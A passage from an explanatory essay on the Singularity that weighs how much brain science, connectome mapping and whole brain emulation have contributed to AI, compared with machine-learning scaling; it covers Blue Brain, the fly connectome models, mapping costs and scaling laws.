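A more specific problem is that nobody knows how the brain encodes information, as the science journalist John Horgan wrote in IEEE Spectrum's 2008 report on the Singularity. In Edge's *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?* (2008), he describes a neural code as a set of rules that turns the electrical pulses of brain cells into perceptions, memories and decisions. A neuron might signal by the number of pulses it fires in a second, by the exact intervals between them, or only in combination with thousands of other neurons. Horgan adds in *Artificial brains are imminent...not!* that a computer has a single fixed machine code, while a brain may have many codes that change with experience. A perfect wiring diagram might then be as hard to use as a disk full of files in an unknown format.

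*When do post-humans show up?* (2010) quotes Kurzweil's response to the report, which was that its critics obviously hadn't read his book. This doesn't answer Horgan, but Kurzweil had a better reply in his earlier work on the auditory system, where engineers matched what a region does without first finding a universal code. However, Novella points out that such successes come from the easiest regions. Parts of the visual cortex contain a grid of neurons that corresponds to the field of view, but nobody knows how a pattern of connections stores a word and its meaning.

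Some later work has avoided the problem. In a 2024 study, neural networks turned recordings from a paralysed man's brain into the words he was trying to say, with up to 97 per cent accuracy. They learned the translation from examples, so the researchers didn't need to know the brain's code. But the study decoded only attempts to speak, and Horgan's problem remains for memories and reasoning. The problem is much smaller for AI than for copying a brain, because a machine can use any internal code that works.

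### What the genome's size shows

Kurzweil's claim about the genome led to a dispute in 2010 with the biologist PZ Myers. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four possible letters, so it holds 6 billion bits, or about 750 million bytes. Kurzweil gave 800 million and estimated that it would compress to about 50 million bytes because the genome is so repetitive. He had earlier put the brain's initial design at about 100 million bytes in his 2001 essay and at 23 million in Edge's *One Half an Argument*. He argued that, on any of these figures, the brain's design before it interacts with the world is no larger than a big computer program.

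In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers (2010) replied that the information in a seed puts no upper bound on the complexity of the process it starts. He wrote that counting the transistors in an Intel processor would tell someone nothing about how much information it took to create all the software that runs on it. He also objected that Kurzweil had no measure of how much scientists knew about the brain, how much they needed to know or how quickly they were learning, so "exponential" growth in knowledge had no starting value.

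Novella mostly sided with Myers. He argued that no brain exists before interaction with an environment, since the visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself and the language areas need exposure to language. Kurzweil had already accepted part of this. In *One Half an Argument*, he estimated that the brain's connections contain a million times as much information as the genome, and he attributed the difference to initial randomness followed by self-organisation.

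The two sides were partly using "complexity" in different senses. Kurzweil meant the length of the instructions, and a short program can produce a very long output. But the genome is an incomplete set of instructions because it works only inside a living cell, much as a compressed file is useless without the program that unpacks it. Myers was more concerned with how hard it is to work out what the instructions do, and their length is a poor guide to that. A file of 50 million bytes can hold any of 2^(400,000,000) different designs, so knowing the size of the right one doesn't help much in finding it.

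Progress in AI has since supported a weaker version of Kurzweil's point. A few hundred lines of code can define and train a small language model, and nearly all the information in the model comes from its training data. So a compact design trained on a great deal of data can produce varied abilities, though engineers didn't get that design from a genome or a brain scan.

Myers's other point, that every neuron of the commonest type in the cortex is "as unique as a snowflake", applies mainly to emulation.

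### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The largest attempts to build a brain in software came from the neuroscientist Henry Markram. In May 2005, his institute in Lausanne, Switzerland, and IBM launched the Blue Brain Project. In a postscript that October, Bostrom wrote that the project first aimed to build, within two to three years, an accurate replica of a neocortical column, a small cylinder of cortex that some neuroscientists regard as a basic unit. The replica would have 10,000 detailed neurons and between 10 and 100 million synapses. The researchers hoped to simulate an entire brain later. In 2009, Markram said that a model of the human brain was possible within ten years.

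In 2015, Blue Brain published its main result, a simulation of about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses in roughly a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex. The simulation reproduced several patterns of electrical activity that experimenters had recorded in real tissue. It didn't learn or perform any task, so it couldn't show whether it included the details that matter for intelligence. The Swiss government paid for most of the project, which ended in December 2024 without simulating a whole human brain.

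Markram also led the Human Brain Project, which the European Union chose in 2013 as one of its flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow aims and its management. A mediation committee agreed with many of the complaints, and Markram lost control of the project in 2015. His successors turned it towards shared tools for researchers. The project ended in September 2023, having spent about €600 million, including about €400 million from the EU. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, a data service called EBRAINS, computers with brain-like circuits, and personalised brain models that surgeons have tested for planning epilepsy operations. It didn't produce a simulated human brain or a design that leading AI developers use.

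Both projects assumed that enough detail would eventually reveal how the brain works. An essay on brain simulation in the journal Inference uses an example from the philosopher Carl Hempel to show why it may not. Wood usually floats and iron usually sinks, but waterlogged wood sinks and a hollow iron sphere floats. Observing more wood and iron won't explain this until someone thinks of specific gravity. Likewise, a simulation with every known detail of a piece of cortex may be as hard to understand as the tissue itself.

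### What AI took from the brain

Smaller and older discoveries about the brain have contributed far more to AI. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron that adds up its inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold. Modern networks still use units of this general kind, though with smoother outputs. Like the brain, they learn by changing the strength of their connections.

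Convolution, long the standard method in image recognition, comes from Hubel and Wiesel's experiments on cats. They found that some cells in the visual cortex respond to an edge at a particular angle in one place, while others respond to the same edge anywhere in a small area. In 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with alternating layers modelled on the two kinds of cell. A convolutional network slides one small filter across the whole image, so a filter of 5 × 5 points needs only 25 adjustable weights. A unit connected to every point of a 200 × 200 image would need 40,000. The brain has no known way to keep thousands of filters identical, so engineers copied its arrangement of cells but used a different mechanism. They did so without answers to the questions that Koch lists as unsolved, which supports Bostrom's view that AI needs only a little neuroscience.

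Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, owes more to psychology than to brain research. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto drew on theories of how animals learn to associate a signal with food. Their programs learn from the prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the program's estimate of the reward it will receive from its present situation onwards, r is the reward it receives next, V(s′) is its estimate from the next situation onwards, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives distant rewards less weight. If δ is positive, the outcome was better than estimated and the program raises its estimate. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine-releasing neurons in monkeys behave much like δ. The neurons fire when juice arrives unexpectedly, but once the monkey has learned that a light predicts the juice, they fire at the light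 instead. In this case the algorithm came first and helped neuroscientists interpret the brain.

Backpropagation, the method that trains almost all of these networks, doesn't come from observing brains. It uses calculus to work out how much each connection contributed to an error, starting from the output and working backwards. The psychologist David Rumelhart popularised it in 1986 with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. They were interested in how minds work, but nobody has shown that the brain sends precise errors back through its synapses, which carry signals in one direction.

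Bostrom regarded backpropagation as biologically unrealistic and thought it worked well only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons. He hoped for more from Hebbian learning, a rule closer to biology in which connections strengthen between neurons that are active together. He had guessed that neuroscience would be ready by 2012. That year brought a breakthrough in AI, when a convolutional network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. It had about 650,000 artificial neurons, and its designers had trained it by backpropagation, which Bostrom had expected to fail at that scale.

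Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, owe even less to neuroscience. Google researchers introduced them in 2017 for translation. One main reason for the design was that it can process all the words of a training sentence at once, which suits graphics processors. Its central operation, called attention, is a weighted average, not a model of human attention. Transformers now rival convolutional networks even at recognising images.

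This record undermines the third step of Kurzweil's argument more than the second. The brain was a useful example, and it encouraged some researchers to keep working on neural networks when most of their colleagues had given up. But the ideas that AI borrowed came from theory, electrode studies in animals and experiments on behaviour, mostly between the 1940s and the 1980s. The exponential improvement in scanning that Kurzweil relied on has contributed very little.

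### Whether AI still needs brain science

Researchers who think AI still needs ideas from neuroscience point to things that people do much better than machines, such as continual learning. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once developers release it, and further training on new material can damage what it learned before. People keep learning for decades with less of this damage. According to a long-standing theory, the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them to the cortex, which changes slowly. In November 2025 Google researchers cited the brain as an inspiration for Nested Learning, a method in which different parts of a network change at different speeds. They tested it on models with about a billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems.

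The gap in learning efficiency that Cotra described for GPT-3 also remains. A 13-year-old has heard at most about 100 million words, while Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much text. The brain uses less power too, running on about 20 watts, while a single H100 chip can use 700.

Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who founds and funds research organisations, has argued that neuroscience could progress faster with better support for unconventional combinations of ideas and methods. In a December 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he suggested that AI researchers have paid too little attention to the brain's built-in reward signals. Evolution may have given people many specific signals that guide what the rest of the brain learns, whereas developers usually train language models on simple objectives such as predicting the next word.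 If so, the brain's older regions might be more useful to study than the cortex, on which Bostrom and Kurzweil concentrated. The hypothesis is plausible, but nobody has yet used it to build a leading AI system.

Others think AI can manage without help from brain science. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton argued that general methods that use more computing eventually beat attempts to build in people's ideas about how minds work. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011, updated January 2026), Cannon argues that the Singularity doesn't require understanding, because people can scan and simulate systems they don't understand. Today's AI is a stronger example than his, since developers successfully train networks while knowing only a little about how they work inside.

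A test in 2025 also supported this side. The company Sapient Intelligence released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small network with a slow module and a fast one, imitating the different speeds at which the brain processes information. It did remarkably well for its size on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size, and the score hardly changed. Most of the benefit came from letting the network revise its answer repeatedly. Two months later Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung dropped the biological design and got a higher score with a network about a quarter of the size. This is one case, but it shows why a brain-inspired system's success doesn't prove that the inspiration was responsible.

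The two camps agree more about what AI lacks than about how to supply it. Sutton himself said in 2025 that language models cannot learn continually from experience, and that understanding a squirrel would take researchers most of the way to human intelligence. He wants machines to learn as animals do, but expects this to come from better learning algorithms, not brain maps. The gaps matter less if developers can keep making up for them with more text and electricity. Inefficient learning is a more serious handicap where examples are scarce or expensive, as in robotics and laboratory science.

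Brain science may gain more from AI than it contributes to AI. In Harvard Gazette's *Why don't we have cures for Alzheimer's, depression?* (2025), the neuroscientist Nicole Rust compares her field to the study of temperature in the seventeenth century, when scientists were still improving their instruments and questions by trial and error. She expects breakthroughs soon, partly because of new developments in AI. Kurzweil expected that understanding the brain would lead to human-level AI, but on Rust's account advanced AI could come first and help scientists understand the brain.

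## Scanning and emulating a whole brain

Whole brain emulation needs brain science because it copies a particular brain, whereas AI developers have managed with little help from the field. If every simulated neuron responds as the real one did and every connection is in the right place, the emulation should think as the original brain did, even if nobody understands how.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to match a brain's outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report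 that it had none.

### The roadmap of 2008

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out the plan that later researchers have built on. It grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007, where experts on neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology discussed what would have to happen before a brain could be emulated. The plan assumes that there is a level of detail between molecules and behaviour at which a model gets everything above that level right without simulating anything below it. Nobody yet knows which level that is, or whether it is the same for every kind of brain.

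The work falls into six stages:

| Stage | Missing in 2008 | Missing in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve and slice the brain | A proven way to preserve a large brain with its synapses intact | A way to cut a whole mammalian brain into ultrathin slices without losing any |
| Image the slices | Microscopes fast enough for more than a speck of tissue | Enough speed for a whole mouse brain, and images that also identify molecules |
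| Trace neurons and synapses | Software that could follow nerve fibres reliably | Software that needs little human correction on mammalian neurons |
| Infer how each part behaves | Recordings of more than a few thousand neurons at once | A recording of over 90 per cent of any animal's neurons, and rules for predicting behaviour from structure |
| Simulate the network | Affordable computers for large networks | Measured values to put into the models, and enough fast memory for mammals |
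| Supply a body and senses | Detailed virtual bodies for most laboratory animals | Routine testing of brain models inside those bodies |

Preservation has advanced furthest. The company 21st Century Medicine combined chemical fixation with deep cooling and won prizes from the Brain Preservation Foundation for preserving a rabbit's brain in 2016 and a pig's in 2018. Electron-microscope images of samples showed well-preserved synapses. Slicing is harder to scale up. A human brain is about 15 centimetres long, so cutting it into slices 30 nanometres thick would produce about 5 million slices. If even a few in a row are missing, a fibre can be hard to follow.

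### The maps so far

Four electron-microscope projects show how far the first three stages have come. The figures are mostly those that Zanichelli and colleagues give.

| Map | Method | Neurons | Synapses | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm *C. elegans*, 1986 | People traced fibres by hand on printed images | about 300 | about 5,000, plus 600 electrical junctions | 15 years; about $16,500 a neuron in 2025 dollars |
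| Adult female fruit fly's brain, 2024 | Software traced, people corrected | about 140,000 | over 50 million | 33 person-years of correction, on images published in 2018 |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, 2025 | Software traced, people corrected a small part | about 120,000 | 523 million | Nine years; programme budget of about $100 million |
| Cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex, 2024 | Software traced, people corrected a small part | about 16,000 | about 150 million | 104 neurons fully corrected |

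The researchers pieced together the worm's map from three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male. They drew on the prints with coloured pens because their computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, wasn't powerful enough. Later teams have mapped about ten individual worms.

Better software accounted for most of the gains in mapping the fly brain. In a 2018 trial, people took an average of 11.2 hours to trace one neuron. The finished map of 2024 required less than half an hour of human correction per neuron. Correction is necessary because tracing software may cut one fibre into pieces, which loses connections, or join two neurons into one, which can create thousands of false connections. In 2025 another team released a corrected map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with about 166,000 neurons in the brain and nerve cord.

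The mouse project, MICrONS, also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a living mouse's visual cortex over six days. Researchers then sliced and imaged the same tissue, so they can compare a neuron's activity with its connections. But by January 2025 people had corrected only about 1,700 axons, the fibres that carry neurons' output, in a sample with 120,000 neurons. The human fragment is less than a millionth of a brain. Neither sample contains a complete circuit, because many fibres extend past its edges.

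The next brain to be mapped completely may be that of a larval zebrafish, which has about 100,000 neurons. Researchers had imaged several by 2025 and were still correcting the tracing. For one fish, they also have about two hours of activity recordings from more than 70,000 neurons, and in 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues expected its wiring diagram in about a year. With both, researchers could test how well wiring predicts activity across almost a whole vertebrate brain.

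Electron microscopes reveal very little about which molecules are present, and using more of them wouldn't change that. Expansion microscopy overcomes this limitation. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells, so that details that were too small before become visible under an ordinary light microscope, and they attach coloured labels to particular proteins. In 2025 one team expanded mouse cortex 16-fold and imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours, finely enough to trace every neuron. At that speed one microscope would need more than 330 years to image a mouse brain, so a five-year project would need nearly 70 microscopes.

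The non-profit E11 Bio has used expansion to make tracing easier. It gives neurons random combinations of 18 proteins, so two pieces of fibre with the same combination probably belong to the same cell, even if a gap separates them. Eighteen proteins allow about 262,000 combinations (2¹⁸), which is too few to give every neuron in a mouse its own but plenty to tell neighbours apart. The method made automatic tracing eight times as accurate in a sample of about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre.

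### Why the worm is still not emulated

Scientists have had the worm's wiring diagram for 40 years, and an ordinary computer can easily simulate 300 neurons. Yet nobody has built a model that reproduces more than a few of the worm's behaviors.

OpenWorm, an open project that began in 2011, simulates the worm from its ion channels to its muscles. Its virtual worm can crawl, but in the version described in 2018, signals passed only from the neurons to the body, so the worm couldn't react to anything. In BAAIWorm, a Chinese model from 2024, signals also pass back to the neurons, and the worm can sense a chemical and zigzag towards it much as a real one does. The model contains 136 of the worm's neurons, and the team checked its models of single cells against recordings from five. The team used a computer search to find synapse values that made the network's overall activity resemble a real worm's.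 The zigzag therefore shows that this wiring can produce the behaviour with some set of synapse values, but these may differ from the real worm's.

The team had to search because a wiring diagram leaves so much out. Suppose neuron A makes ten synapses onto neuron B. The diagram doesn't show whether A makes B more or less likely to fire, how strongly, or for how long. The size of a synapse is a clue to its strength, but the effect also depends on receptor molecules that electron microscopes can't identify. Modellers can't safely fill the gaps with data from other worms, because as many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. A model averaged across several worms may therefore not match any real one.

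Neurons also send some signals outside the wiring by releasing neuromodulators, chemicals that drift to other cells and change how they respond over seconds to hours. In 2023 a team at Princeton used light to trigger the neurons in worms' heads one at a time and watched the others. They measured 23,433 pairs and found that signals often didn't travel as expected from the wiring, partly because of these chemicals. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, the largest family of neuromodulators, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that included them.

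Modellers could use some recordings of neural activity to set the unknown values and the rest to test the result. One of the best sets of recordings covers about 150 neurons in the heads of some 60 worms, for 16 minutes each. But recordings alone often can't show which neurons affect which. If neuron B regularly fires just after neuron A, A may be exciting B, or a third neuron may be driving both. Triggering or silencing A would reveal which explanation is right. In 2023 a group of researchers proposed doing this for every neuron in the worm, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments.

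A purely statistical approach needs far more data. One team trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. They estimated that predicting about two minutes would require recordings from about 8,400 worms, based on how quickly the error fell as they added data.

Sceptics can fairly cite the worm as proof that a connectome isn't enough, but it is weaker evidence that emulation is impossible, because nobody has yet collected the other data. Researchers first controlled worm neurons with light only in 2005, and a worm's brain bends as it crawls, which makes single cells hard to follow. The worm may also be an awkward place to start, because many of its neurons send smoothly varying signals instead of the all-or-nothing pulses common in larger brains, and it relies unusually heavily on signals outside its synapses.

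### What the fly's wiring can predict

The fly's connectome has already proved more useful than the worm's. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of more than 127,000 of its neurons. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks the total away, and fires if it reaches a threshold. The strength of the connection between any two neurons is:

strength = ± W × number of synapses

The number of synapses comes from the connectome. The sign depends on the chemical the first neuron probably releases, which other researchers had predicted from the images. W is the same for the whole brain and was the only value the team had to fit. They chose it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

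The team then used the model to predict which neurons would respond to tastes or to a touch on the antennae, and what silencing or activating particular cells would do. Of the 164 predictions they could compare with experiments on real flies, 91 per cent were correct. One prediction was that a little-understood group of taste neurons suppresses feeding. Because the model had only one fitted value, its accuracy is strong evidence that wiring carries a great deal of information about function.

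Most of these tests involved fairly direct routes from the senses to feeding or grooming, where it matters most which neurons excite which. The model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them, whereas a real brain is always active. The model also has no electrical junctions, almost no neuromodulation and no ability to learn. Its success therefore doesn't extend to memory, sleep or courtship. Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 report on the field, which gives these results in detail.

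Another group, led by Janne Lappalainen, found a way to fill in some of the missing values. They modelled about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system, kept the wiring fixed, and trained the unknown values until the network could detect motion in film clips. The simulated neurons developed many of the known properties of the real ones. This method works when researchers know what a circuit is for, as with motion detection, but they don't know this for most of the human brain.

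### The "uploaded" fly of 2026

In early March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly controlled by a simulated brain. According to Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, chief executive Michael Andregg seemed to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, and the posts drew millions of views.

Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was more modest. It calls the fly a work in progress and acknowledges that the work builds on the published connectome and other groups' brain models. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reports that the brain model came from Shiu's 2024 paper and that Eon had not released the new part, the link between brain and body.

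Critics focused on that link. A fly's brain sends commands to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which works out the leg movements. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks how the model could control a body when it seemed to have no nerve cord. It also asks for signs of known brain activity, such as the moving patch of active neurons that tracks which way a real fly is facing. Some of the criticism came from the company's own advisers. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, said he had advised Eon not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

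Two weeks later, other researchers connected a neural network based on the worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body and used deep learning to make the combination work. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the worm's network could control the fly's body too. A worm has no legs, so its wiring can't contain instructions for walking, and the training must have supplied the skill. When a trained component lies between the brain and the muscles, a video of a fly walking realistically is therefore poor evidence that the brain model is right. A better test would be to silence the same neurons in the model and in living flies and see whether both change in the same way, as Shiu's team did for feeding.

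Virtual bodies have become very good. NeuroMechFly, which a Swiss group built from X-ray scans, has 65 body segments and can follow a scent while avoiding obstacles. But simple or trained programs provide most of its control. A realistic next step is to join such a body to a brain and nerve cord from one animal, since the male fly's map now includes both.

### The cost of a mouse and a human

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At that price, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for the images and $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing, and would take up to 17 years.

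Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, written after a year's work on a 175-page report on emulation, is much more optimistic. It suggests that a mouse brain could now take about five years and $100 million. The estimate relies on expansion microscopy, E11 Bio's protein labels and PATHFINDER, a Google tracing tool that can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. Proofreading a mouse brain at that rate would take about 760 years of continuous running, or five years with about 150 streams at once.

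| Basis | Cost per neuron | Mouse, 70 million neurons | Human, 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1986 worm map | $16,500 | $1.2 trillion | $1,400 trillion |
| Recent zebrafish maps | $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Asimov Press's forecast for the mouse | $1.40 | $100 million | $120 billion |

The human figures are probably too low, because human neurons are larger than those of any animal in the table. A human brain has about 3,000 times the volume of a mouse brain, so scaling the $100 million by volume gives $300 billion.

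The forecast of $100 million is a plausible target but not yet a realistic budget. It relies on three techniques, two of which have been shown only on pieces of mouse tissue thousands of times smaller than the whole brain. An American project to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus started with a budget of $33 million, which would scale to about $1.5 billion for a whole mouse brain. Between 1986 and 2025, the cost per neuron halved about every five years on average. At that pace, the cost of a human map would not fall to $1 billion until the 2090s. Costs have fallen faster since AI took over most of the tracing, so that date is pessimistic, but a human map in the 2030s would require them to fall much faster than they ever have.

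The fourth stage would remain after the map was finished, and in mammals it poses a problem that money may not solve. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can follow single neurons only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a living mouse's brain. The largest recording covers about a million neurons, little more than 1 per cent of those in the brain. It takes two readings a second, while some neurons fire 50 times a second or more. Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable way to record every neuron in a mouse. They propose to learn the rules that link structure to behaviour in worms, fish and flies, where scientists can measure both, and then apply them to mammals. This is the most sensible plan available, but nobody has shown that those rules carry over from a fly to a mouse.

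Computing is further ahead than measurement. In late 2025, American and Japanese researchers simulated a mouse's entire cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. They built it from databases of cell types and of the connections between regions, so it matches a mouse's cortex statistically but doesn't copy any particular mouse's. Eon said in March 2026 that it planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, sooner than even the five-year estimate for mapping one.

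For humans, some researchers have turned to an easier goal, the digital twin, a model of a living person's brain that they keep updating with new measurements. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* reports that Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues argue that measurement limits such twins more than computing does. Electron microscopes need dead tissue, so Zhang's group expects twins to combine detailed maps of small samples with whole-brain scans that are far too coarse to show synapses. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data to be collected over five years, and notes doubts about its usefulness and feasibility. Such a twin might help doctors, but it wouldn't contain the individual connections that an emulation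 needs.

An Asimov Press article predicts the first human emulation within the next few decades. That can't be ruled out, but no one has yet completed all six stages even for a worm, and fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem.

### Kurzweil's nanobots

Kurzweil expected much faster progress. In his 2001 essay, he predicted complete maps of the human brain by the third decade of the century. Billions of nanobots, each no bigger than a blood cell, would travel through every capillary in a living brain, record what they passed and send out the data by radio. He called 2030 a conservative date for this and thought the only remaining problems were the robots' size and cost.

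Nobody has built such a robot, and size and cost aren't the only obstacles. A synapse may lie 20 micrometres from the nearest capillary, about a thousand times the width of the gap between its two neurons. A nanobot would have to see that gap through living tissue, which no microscope of any size can do at that distance. The images of a whole human brain would also take up 2 × 10²¹ bytes, which a radio link of 10 billion bits a second would need some 50,000 years to transmit. If the nanobots traced the wiring themselves and sent only a table of connections, the same link would need about six months, but each robot would then have to do work that now takes a data centre.

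Kurzweil's other method, slicing a preserved brain, has worked better, and scientists used it to make every map described here. But he underestimated the detail required. He described a planned scan of a mouse brain at just under 200 nanometres as very close to the resolution needed. Tracing every fibre requires a resolution of about 10 to 20 nanometres, and going from 200 to 10 multiplies the number of points in the image by 8,000. A five-year project to map a mouse brain this way would finish in 2031 if it started now, a year after the date he gave for scanning living people.

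## Software and learning algorithms

Human-level AI depends on software that people write or train. A faithful copy of a human brain would remove the need to program intelligence, but nobody is close to making one. Early writers on the Singularity disagreed about how hard this software would be to develop, and some thought the difficulty could prevent the Singularity.

### Whether better hardware brings better software

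Moravec expected better software to follow from better hardware, largely because fast machines can learn what programmers can't write by hand. The best robot programs were handmade at 1 MIPS, but at 100 MIPS a program could weigh many hypotheses at once, with so many adjustable values that a learning procedure set them better than a person could. Programs that read printed text used handmade detectors for parts of letters on the 10-MIPS computers of the late 1980s, and could learn unusual typefaces from examples once computers passed 100 MIPS. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated in 1992, used hundreds of hours of recorded speech to learn to detect words.

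Chess is the best test of Moravec's view. While most AI researchers were stuck with 1-MIPS machines, computer companies gave chess programmers much faster ones for the prestige. Chess programs went from very weak in 1956 to world-champion level in 1997. Moravec credited a handful of good ideas and especially a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could examine. Chess isn't an entirely fair comparison, since it has exact rules and rewards fast searching more than most tasks do.

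Vinge expected capable software to arrive only after hardware had surpassed the brain, but he also described how it might never arrive. In his 1993 scenario, hardware performance levels off because people can't automate hardware design.

Vinge (2005) called a later version "Legacy Software Forever". In one form of it, programmers find that they can't manage complexity above a certain limit. He proposed a counterpart to Moore's law, named after Murphy, in which the most that software can achieve grows only with the logarithm of what the hardware can do:

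software effectiveness = k × log(hardware effectiveness)

If hardware doubles every two years, software then gains only the same fixed amount every two years.

*What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) describes a scenario in which software failures end Moore's law for economic reasons. Projects meant to exploit faster hardware fail so badly that their backers abandon them. Customers stop paying for chips that nobody can use properly, and manufacturers slow down, even though physics would allow Moore's law to continue. Vinge imagined that people would call this period the Age of Failed Dreams, but he still thought the Singularity was the most likely outcome, barring a catastrophe.

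Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, argued in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) that someone would have to write the software that starts the Singularity, and that humans had shown no sign of being able to do so. He thought software was already holding computers back, and described a reverse Moore's law in which software gets slower and more bloated as processors get faster. His laptop from about 1990 had indexed its files in an hour, but his much faster laptop in 2000 had to run overnight.

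Lanier gave several reasons. Many programs take disproportionately longer as the amount of data grows. If the time rises with the square of the amount of data, for example, doubling both the data and the processor's speed still doubles the wait (2² ÷ 2 = 2). Large programs also accumulate old code whose parts don't fit together well, and one small mistake can make the whole program fail. He conceded that speech recognition and translation had improved. Moravec had noted that speech recognition programs already learned from examples.

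In his reply on Edge, Kurzweil accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism" and called many of his arguments anecdotes. This was a weak answer, because Lanier's point about how running times grow is mathematical. The success of machine learning provided a better answer.

### How learning came to scale

Lanier was largely right about software that people write line by line. Large programs still contain old code and still crash. But AI developers found that a fairly short program with a simple learning rule keeps getting better when they give it more data and computing power. Vinge had partly foreseen this too. In his 2005 talk, he described programming as a kind of teaching and expected the resulting software to waste far more computing power than any programmer of the time would have dared.

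The learning rule is called gradient descent. A network starts with random parameters and makes predictions about some examples, and the program measures how wrong they are. This measure is the loss, L. Backpropagation works out how the loss would change with each parameter w, and the program then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss:

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this many thousands of times.

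Bostrom wrote in 1998 that backpropagation "doesn't scale well" because training time rises steeply with the size of the network and because the method needs a correct answer for every output, which he thought was hard to supply outside specialised tasks.

Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations. Larger networks also need more data, so one with ten times the parameters usually takes about a hundred times the computing. GPT-3 had 1.75 × 10¹¹ parameters and trained on 3 × 10¹¹ tokens, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations. Computing on this scale was practical because graphics processors do the necessary multiplications in parallel. In 2012, AlexNet trained on only two gaming graphics cards in less than a week.

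The shortage of correct answers was easier to overcome. For AlexNet, researchers had already paid people to label more than a million pictures. Language models don't need labels, because the correct answer is the next word in the text. Most of the written web could therefore be used for training.

Networks with many layers were also hard to train because backpropagation multiplies slopes together as it works back through the layers, and the units common in the 1990s had a slope of at most ¼. After ten layers the signal could shrink to (¼)¹⁰, less than a millionth of its original size, unless large parameters made up for it, and the early layers would barely learn. AlexNet used units with a slope of 1 whenever they were active. From 2015, many networks also had shortcuts that carry the signal past layers. For language, the standard network had been the LSTM, which reads text one token at a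 time and so can't make full use of parallel chips. Transformers can process the tokens in a text in parallel during training.

Scaling laws then showed developers what they would get for their money. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly as networks, data and computing grow. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote the relationship as:

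L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that remains however good the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from limited parameters, and the third is the error from limited data. Hoffmann's team put α at about 0.34, so multiplying the parameters by ten divides the second term by about 2.2. They also found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, while Kaplan's team had recommended putting most additional computing into larger networks. With the same computing, DeepMind's Chinchilla outperformed a model four times its size.

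These laws resemble Vinge's counterpart to Moore's law, because each tenfold increase in computing reduces the loss by less than the one before. But his Age of Failed Dreams also depended on customers finding the improvements worthless. Small reductions in loss brought abilities that people would pay for, such as writing working code, and demand for AI chips now exceeds supply. Developers could also estimate a model's loss before training it, which made large projects less risky than the ones Vinge imagined.

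### Learning from results

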